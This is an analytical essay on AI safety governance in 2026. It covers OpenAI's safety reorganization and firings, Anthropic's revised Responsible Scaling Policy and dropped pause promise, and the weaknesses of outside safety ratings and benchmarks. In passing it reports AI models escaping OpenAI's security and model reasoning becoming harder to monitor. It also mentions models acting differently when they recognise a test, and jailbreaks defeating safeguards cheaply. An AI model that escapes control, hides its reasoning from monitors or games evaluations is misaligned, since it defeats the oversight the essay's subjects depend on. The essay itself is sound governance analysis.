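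The count still supports the critics' view of Superalignment. The number of people working on AGI safety fell by almost half, which integration alone would not explain. OpenAI also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, so the AGI safety group shrank from roughly 4 percent of the company to 1 percent. The percentages exaggerate the decline somewhat, because hiring salespeople doesn't by itself create a need for more safety researchers. OpenAI's loss was also larger than the industry's, because some of the work continued at Anthropic, where Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder on Goldman's list of departures, went.

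OpenAI's August statement on the 2026 reorganization named a leader and three subject areas but gave no numbers. Even a full list of staff would not show how much safety work is being done, because 30 people who spend a fifth of their time on safety do less of it than 10 who work on it full time. Outsiders would need to know how many hours people spent on safety before and after the reorganization.

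The next test is who can delay a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that he was no longer a member and that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

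None of this gave the Preparedness team a veto. The formal power to stop a release belonged to executives and the board, so splitting up the team would not have removed that power, but it might have weakened the advice they received.

Formal powers also matter less than what happens when someone uses them or asks others to. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about poor security months before OpenAI's models escaped. The executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. This supports the critics' view that OpenAI put release dates ahead of safety. But the warnings came before the July merger, so OpenAI also failed to act on them under its older structure, when it still had a separate head of safety systems and an undisputed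 Preparedness team.

OpenAI did slow down after the breach. eWeek reported that the company had paused advanced training while it worked on alignment benchmarks, and 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns. So its integrated organization can hold back a model, at least when the danger is obvious and the public is watching. A delay that came before any incident and cost the company real revenue would be stronger evidence of authority.

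A record without delays could mean that executives overrule safety staff, or that safety staff solve problems early enough to keep launches on schedule, which is what Chen said he wanted. A list of the safeguards staff recommended, with the date of each recommendation and what leaders decided, would distinguish these cases much better than a count of delays.

In late September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring companies to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sealed test environments during research to monitoring after release. Both documents are consistent with the claim that safety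 work now influences more decisions. However, they are also visible work, and a plan for safeguards is weaker evidence than a safeguard that has caught a problem.

At about the time OpenAI published its proposal on safety cases, it fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three say that Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. The three told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

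Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind the firings. But the problem described in the letter could exist even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees may stop raising concerns if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. This matters especially in an integrated organization, which depends on safety staff disagreeing with the colleagues they work beside. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees also signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, far more than ever worked on Superalignment. Interest in safety therefore extends beyond the safety teams, though signing a petition takes much less time than fixing a monitor.

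### Responsibility and rank in other fields

Two studies from other fields compare formal arrangements with results. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined how companies tried to get more women and Black people into management. They combined a survey of 708 private US workplaces with the workforce figures those workplaces reported to the government between 1971 and 2002. They checked whether the makeup of management changed after a workplace adopted a particular program, allowing for lasting differences between workplaces.

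Diversity training, which tries to reduce managers' biases, did not raise the share of managers from any of the groups studied. Making someone responsible for diversity worked better. After a workplace created a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19 percent, a Black woman by 27 percent and a Black man by 12 percent. These are changes in odds, so the changes in actual numbers could be small. If Black women had held 2 percent of management jobs, a 27 percent rise in the odds would bring them to about 2.5 percent. Appointing full-time diversity staff also helped, and training was more effective in companies that had made someone responsible.

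The committees usually included people from several departments and were responsible for checking progress, so they had both the reach of an integrated structure and a clear mandate. A developer might do the same by spreading its safety researchers across product groups while keeping one group responsible for tracking unresolved risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied rank more directly. They built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at about 70 of the largest US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

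Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. Most large banks had somebody in charge of risk, so most of the useful information was in that person's standing. An officer who earns nearly as much as the head of trading can probably refuse a profitable trade more easily than one several levels below.

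By that standard, the reporting line at OpenAI is more informative than the name of any team. In the July arrangement, the head of safety was two levels below the chief research officer. On the other hand, safety gained a vice president who also has authority over research, and Glaese may have more influence over how OpenAI trains its models than the leader of a separate team would. The bank study doesn't show which effect is larger, because it did not compare a separate risk department with one inside the trading business.

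Both studies are observational, so neither proves that responsibility or rank caused the better results. A workplace may create a diversity committee just when its leaders have decided to promote more women anyway. A bank's caution may lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid dangerous loans. If so, raising the risk officer's pay at a reckless bank would do little to reduce its risk. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that low risk caused the high score, but it doesn't remove the influence of a cautious culture that lasts for years.

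A diversity committee can point to promotions, and a bank's risk officer can point to loan losses. The head of safety at an AI company may have to argue for delaying a model because of a harm that has never happened, against colleagues who can state exactly how much revenue the delay will cost. Rank matters more in that position because the head of safety will less often win on the evidence alone. But if outsiders started to reward companies for well-paid safety executives, a developer could raise the salary and the title while continuing to overrule the person who held them.

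## Do published safety frameworks change what developers do?

A head of safety who wants to delay a model is more likely to succeed if the company has already publicly promised to do so. Safety frameworks contain such promises. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

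Anthropic's RSP is the most useful framework to study because one of the people who ran it has described its effects inside the company. Anthropic also withdrew the RSP's strongest promise in February 2026, so comparing the company's conduct before and after gives some evidence of the promise's effect.

### From threshold to safeguard

The original RSP consisted of if-then commitments, which work in four steps:

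1. The developer names a dangerous ability and sets a threshold, the level at which that ability calls for more protection.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer applies stricter safeguards.
4. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer delays training or release until they are.

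A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards for this threshold, including classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls, partly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anthropic calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In 2023, it left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

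Testing was the weakest step. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

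The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to apply. A developer can reach it if AI progress runs at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

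Suppose the measured gain is 40-fold. If a normal year brings a 6.3-fold gain, progress is twice as fast as usual and meets the threshold. With a normal gain of ninefold, it is only about 1.7 times as fast and falls short. Anthropic has to estimate the normal rate because it can no longer observe a year in which AI contributed nothing to the research.

### What the framework got done

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the RSP. In February 2026 he published a long personal account of the original policy's effects. He had promoted that policy and wanted the replacement, and outsiders can check little of what he wrote. The parts that count against his own earlier work are easier to believe.

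Karnofsky considers protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, the clearest success. The work required good classifiers, and engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep both up to date. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partner companies selling access to the models ran the same checks. Many of these people had more pressing work. The RSP made jailbreak protection a declared company-wide goal, and a senior officer followed its progress across departments. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like the RSP.

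If Karnofsky is right, the framework had a scale effect, because it led Anthropic to do safety work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial work. How much risk this removed is less clear. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much of the company's energy. One critic estimated that an attacker could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay someone building a weapon. The critic acknowledged spending only about five hours on the question. The declared goal also did not prevent the eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic later disclosed.

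Publishing an account of its safeguards also helped Anthropic. In 2025 the company wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard, and compiling it showed staff where the defenses were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a classifier in an internal meeting, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

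### Work that the framework displaced

Karnofsky has a mixed view of the RSP's effect on security. He thinks it was good that the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security staff and resources faster. The RSP also concentrated effort on preventing theft of the model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are very large files, so a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. For example, copying a terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days.

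Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. This is an insider's description of the composition effect. He gives no figures, so we can't tell from his account whether the loss was larger than the gain from having more people and resources for security.

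Anthropic's change log also shows how the wording of a policy can take up attention. In its October 2024 review of the RSP's first year, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had missed the letter of its rules. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had improved the tests and extended the interval to six months. Another lapse could have mattered more, though an outsider checking only the dates would have missed it. Some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers, and without these methods a dangerous model can look harmless.

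In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Karnofsky says some people had understood it to cover even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he thinks, perhaps rightly, was unrealistic in the time available.

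The higher safety levels caused the worst problems. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Company leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years. Staff could attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or they could make gradual improvements and hope that the models would not cross the thresholds that soon.

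This also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

One decision shortly before the rewrite shows how hard that is to judge. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two AI research thresholds, although it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and subjective. It had earlier applied stricter safeguards because of similar doubt about biological weapons. This time it kept to its finding but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable new models. Declaring that the model had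 crossed the threshold would have made some of this safety work mandatory.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. It kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but promised much less about future ones. The probable effects of the main changes differ:

| Change | Signaling value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the implied promise to pause | Much lower | Lower, if Anthropic would really have paused and rivals would not have made up for it |
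| Made protection against state-backed theft a recommendation for the whole industry | Lower | Unchanged today, probably lower later |
| Removed the lower AI research threshold and the safety argument it required | Lower | Slightly lower, since other reports cover some of the same ground |
| Added regular Risk Reports | Higher | Probably higher, if disclosure leads to repairs |
| Added a non-binding Roadmap of safety goals | Higher, though less than a binding promise would bring | Depends on which goals Anthropic chooses |

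Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause that originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic started from strong safeguards but could lower them if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the current policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

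In the second case, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold. Outsiders know even less, so they could rarely show that it had broken this promise.

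The standard for preventing theft of model weights is Security Level 4 on a scale by the research organization RAND, and meeting it would protect the weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends this standard for all developers whose models pass the higher thresholds. Its plans for itself are to run research projects on security and to keep logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

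Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its August 2026 *Risk Report*, for instance, breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight claims and lists the argument's limitations, so a critic can challenge a particular step. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals would cause the danger anyway, it must describe those rivals' models and safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

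The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic reports on its own progress. Karnofsky expects ambitious but achievable goals to motivate staff better than standards nobody knows how to meet. He concedes that embarrassment and a bad performance review are weaker threats than having to stop training new models.

### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and all other developers' models add 10. A pause that halved Anthropic's contribution would lower the total by 0.5 points. But if losing Anthropic's research and example raised the other developers' contribution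 by more than 5 percent, the total would rise.

The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic's position at the frontier makes its rivals safer. Nobody has measured this, and people at Anthropic have an interest in believing the effect is large. One objector added that a developer can no longer claim to be the cautious one if it matches the speed of reckless competitors.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have led to action on the whole industry's behalf. But Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist, and several companies close behind would have treated it as an opportunity to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could be right in other circumstances but does not trust anyone to specify them in advance.

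The angriest objections came from people who had relied on the promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. The same critic recalled some employees saying that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his own writing had always presented such policies as a route to regulation. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment.

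Anthropic benefited from that impression whether or not the promise was firm. Someone who took a job there because of it had already worked there for years by the time the company changed the policy. OpenAI's compute pledge had the same weakness.

How much Anthropic reduced safety by dropping its promise to pause depends on how likely it was to keep that promise. Suppose outsiders thought there was a 50 percent chance that it would pause if its safeguards fell short, but the true chance was 5 percent. Dropping the promise would then remove a great deal of reassurance, but only a twentieth of the risk reduction that a certain pause would have brought. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely.

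Their first reaction was nevertheless rather negative, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with new reporting requirements. They would have liked Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, and they point out that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

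In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi finds almost no meaningful commitments left about model releases. In his reading, Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but also decides what counts as a good argument.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law did not prevent the change. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If a company can be fined for breaking promises in its legally required framework, it has a reason to put its specific promises in a different document.

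### What Anthropic did after February 2026

Karnofsky claims that the old promise distorted Anthropic's priorities. If so, removing it should have freed the company to do more of the neglected security work and to assess its models more frankly. There is more evidence of franker assessments than of additional security work.

By April 2, Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals. It had launched its exploratory security research projects and finished an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both were modest achievements, since launching a project is much easier than completing it. A more substantial goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least equaled the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal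 on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with outside testers' attacks on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

This suggests that a non-binding goal can still lead a developer to complete difficult work, although Anthropic judged its own result. But the work concerned classifiers for biological weapons, which the old RSP had already favored. Anthropic has not published comparable evidence, such as staff hours or the number of known weaknesses still unfixed, that it did more of the small security repairs Karnofsky thought it had neglected. His claim about displaced security work is therefore plausible but untested.

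The record on frankness is better. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and the unmonitored agents, both unflattering to the company. Version 3.0 is probably not the only reason for these disclosures, since California and the European Union expect developers to report broadly similar information, as Williams and Freund note.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met its AI research threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements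 can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold through the progress it expects.

The declaration fits Karnofsky's account, since Anthropic made it when doing so no longer required a pause. Other explanations are that the models had improved a great deal since February and that a company about to sell shares may gain from telling investors that AI is speeding up its research. Some reluctance may also have remained even without the penalty, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

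The old promise would also have begun to bind Anthropic around November. Version 3.0 had adopted the definition Anthropic previously used for its higher AI research threshold, which people associated with protection from state-backed hackers. Under the old policy, a model at that level would have forced Anthropic to have such protection, pause, or invoke the escape clause. Karnofsky had argued in February for changing the policy early, because a change at the last possible moment would look worse and that moment might come soon.

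On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He also called for federal rules that could pause AI training.

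So a developer can delay a release without having promised to. Going six weeks without a new product is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic set a date by which outsiders can check what it did. But the sacrifice was much smaller than the pause of possibly several years that Karnofsky thought the old standard might require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which by itself would not stop Anthropic from using the model internally or training the next one. The delay also had signaling value, since Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposed principles for AI legislation.

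The written policy has changed less since February. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, and version 3.2 let the oversight trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October version of the Roadmap added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

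### When a release tests the wording

In February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, according to Gallagher, whose article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks company safety policies. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

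OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside critics who examined the text, concluded that it was not ambiguous. Gallagher, also a critic, identifies a weakness that exists even if OpenAI's reading is correct, which is that the safeguards became compulsory only after the company found an ability it could not reliably test for.

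Anthropic had handled uncertainty the other way with ASL-3, applying the safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. It had also found them affordable. The two cases suggest that a framework changes behavior most when a company can comply at a reasonable cost, and that a company facing an expensive requirement may be tempted to reinterpret or rewrite it.

OpenAI responded more forcefully in August to signs that Astra might have reached the framework's "critical" level. But that response came after the breach at Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably would have acted even without a framework. The published levels did give staff and outsiders a shared way to describe how serious the danger was.

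Even a precise commitment can leave questions open. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The score alone is not enough to tell whether that model was more honest or xAI had trained it until it passed the test.

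## What do outside ratings reward, and what do they miss?

Few people have time to read a dozen safety frameworks and the reports that go with them. Investors, journalists and officials can instead use a grade from someone who has. Ratings have an advantage over a company's own account because the same graders ask every company the same questions. But graders can use only the evidence they can find, and a company that wants a better grade may look for the easiest way to get one.

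### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it hopes the Index will put reputational pressure on companies. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest in early December.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, with 37 indicators in total. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

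| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information Sharing | Existential Safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
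| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

Small differences in these scores mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have made up the difference by each raising OpenAI's grade one step in a single domain. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition is therefore weak evidence that its safety work got worse. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger.

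The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. If answering and scoring were unrelated, that would happen about once in 126 times. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answers also give reviewers more evidence, and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. This was the first edition in which xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The lack of answers was probably not the only reason, since the Index also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

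Some of the disagreement about the Index is more about values than evidence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the Index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. Mistral's customers can add the safety controls they need, and the company considers it a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Axios also notes that several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A reviewer who cared more about concentrated power could rank Mistral higher on the same evidence.

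### Documents and changes in practice

A company can satisfy some indicators by publishing a document, signing a statement or answering questions, while others require it to change how it builds, tests or runs its systems. The table below sorts all 37 indicators by their definitions in the Index.

| Domain | A document, statement or signature can be enough | Requires a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
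| Risk Assessment | Explaining how testers draw out a model's full ability | Tests for dangerous abilities; trials of how much a model helps people cause harm; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | None | Results on four sets of safety benchmarks; protecting safeguards when customers retrain a model; watermarks; privacy; handling of incidents; military use |
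| Safety Frameworks | What the published framework says about identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk (four indicators) | None |
| Existential Safety | A strategy for extreme risks | Internal monitoring and control; safety research; support for outside research |
| Governance and Accountability | Publishing a whistleblowing policy; the quality of that policy | Legal structure; whether staff can in fact raise concerns safely |
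| Information Sharing | Publishing the standing instructions given to models; publishing their intended behavior; reporting to the G7; signing the EU's code of practice; joining the 2024 Seoul commitments; answering the survey; endorsing a statement on superintelligence; acknowledging extreme risks | Reporting serious incidents; conduct toward proposed safety laws |

By this count, a developer can satisfy 16 of the 37 indicators with documents alone. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, those 16 would make up 45 percent of the overall score. An indicator for safety frameworks would count more than twice as much as one for current harms, because the first domain has four indicators and the second has nine.

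Some of these placements are debatable. A company that signs the EU's code takes on obligations, and a good whistleblowing policy may protect people who use it. Documents can also affect a company internally, as when Anthropic's framework made jailbreak protection a company-wide goal. But the three leading companies all received their best grade in Information Sharing, where documents alone are most often enough to earn credit, and their worst in Existential Safety. This pattern would appear whether they preferred the easier work or were working hard on extreme risks that nobody yet knows how to control.

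The advice that accompanies the grades is similarly mixed. The Future of Life Institute presents it as a way for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Its advice to the four companies without a safety framework includes publishing one. That would take little effort, but it might not lower risk, given the record of the chemical industry's voluntary code. Other recommendations would take more effort. The Index recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of using a model internally before many employees use it. OpenAI could raise its grade without doing either if it improved in other areas.

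Even the indicators in the right-hand column reward only practices that reviewers can learn about. The survey could reveal some hidden work, but 16 of its questions are about whistleblowing and only three are about AI systems that companies use internally. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Outside ratings can miss safety failures that developers have not yet disclosed, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. In July, the Index named the classifiers as one of the industry's constructive attempts to deal with extreme risks, although its panel considered all such attempts inadequate. On August 14, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in their use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the classifiers had not been running on contractors'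 conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap had ended before the Index stopped collecting evidence, but the reviewers had no way to know about it.

The classifiers were nonetheless a costly signal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full an October reply in which Amodei listed Anthropic's strong biological safeguards among its commercially expensive safety measures. Anthropic could have lost a lot of business by blocking harmless requests from paying customers while leaving contractors unscreened. That gap may have done little damage, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them.

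A rating can discourage disclosure. One of the Index's two new indicators covers publicly reported safety incidents, so a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never searches. The Index partly offsets this by also grading how companies respond to incidents and whether they report them. The net effect depends on how individual reviewers weigh those indicators.

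### Benchmarks that measure ability instead

Four of the nine indicators for current harms use published benchmarks. It is harder to score well on these with statements alone, because someone has to run the model. But the weakness that Ren and colleagues found in MT-Bench in 2024 also affected benchmarks in several, but not all, other areas of safety research.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks on which scores closely followed models' ability. More factual knowledge raises a model's score, whether or not the model tends to tell the truth. ETHICS, which tests whether models can judge if various acts are acceptable, had a similar weakness. Recognizing what most people consider wrong is partly a matter of knowledge, and a model that correctly labels lying as wrong can still lie.

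The connection between general ability and calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended on the formula used to measure calibration. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The stronger model scores 0.09 and the weaker one 0.24, so the Brier score mostly rewards being right. A measure that compares only confidence and accuracy gives both models zero, the best possible score. Ren and colleagues found that a measure of this kind had little connection with general ability.

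More capable models did not generally score better on tests of jailbreak resistance or of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They scored as more dangerous on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons. A developer could not count on larger models to improve these scores, so an improvement was better evidence of specific safety work.

Later research measures honesty better. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count an answer as a lie only when it contradicts that belief. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, which supports the 2024 criticism of TruthfulQA. The Index now uses benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety that cover honesty under pressure, calibration and appropriate refusals, so at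 least part of its evidence avoids that problem.

Even when a test measures safety separately from ability, a developer can train for it, as xAI may have done with a model that scored just below the company's own limit on MASK. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

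Another kind of evidence comes from attacking a model's safeguards directly, as FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, did in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker must spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300.

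The AI Safety Index had given Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F that month. Those grades and FAR.AI's results can both be right, because the Index covers much more than resistance to attack, and Google has a fuller framework and more outside testing than xAI. But someone using the Index to judge how easily a would-be poisoner could misuse each company's model would have expected a larger difference between the two than FAR.AI found. FAR.AI tested only one model from each of four companies, so its results do not show how well the Index's grades predict safeguards in general.

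### A zero for security

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, so a theft could undo most of the developer's other precautions. Yet the Index does not cover spending on protecting weights, which the Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose. It covers how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models instead.

In their AIES conference paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did try to score how well companies protect model weights. Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, starting in 2023, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outside attackers and their own staff. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

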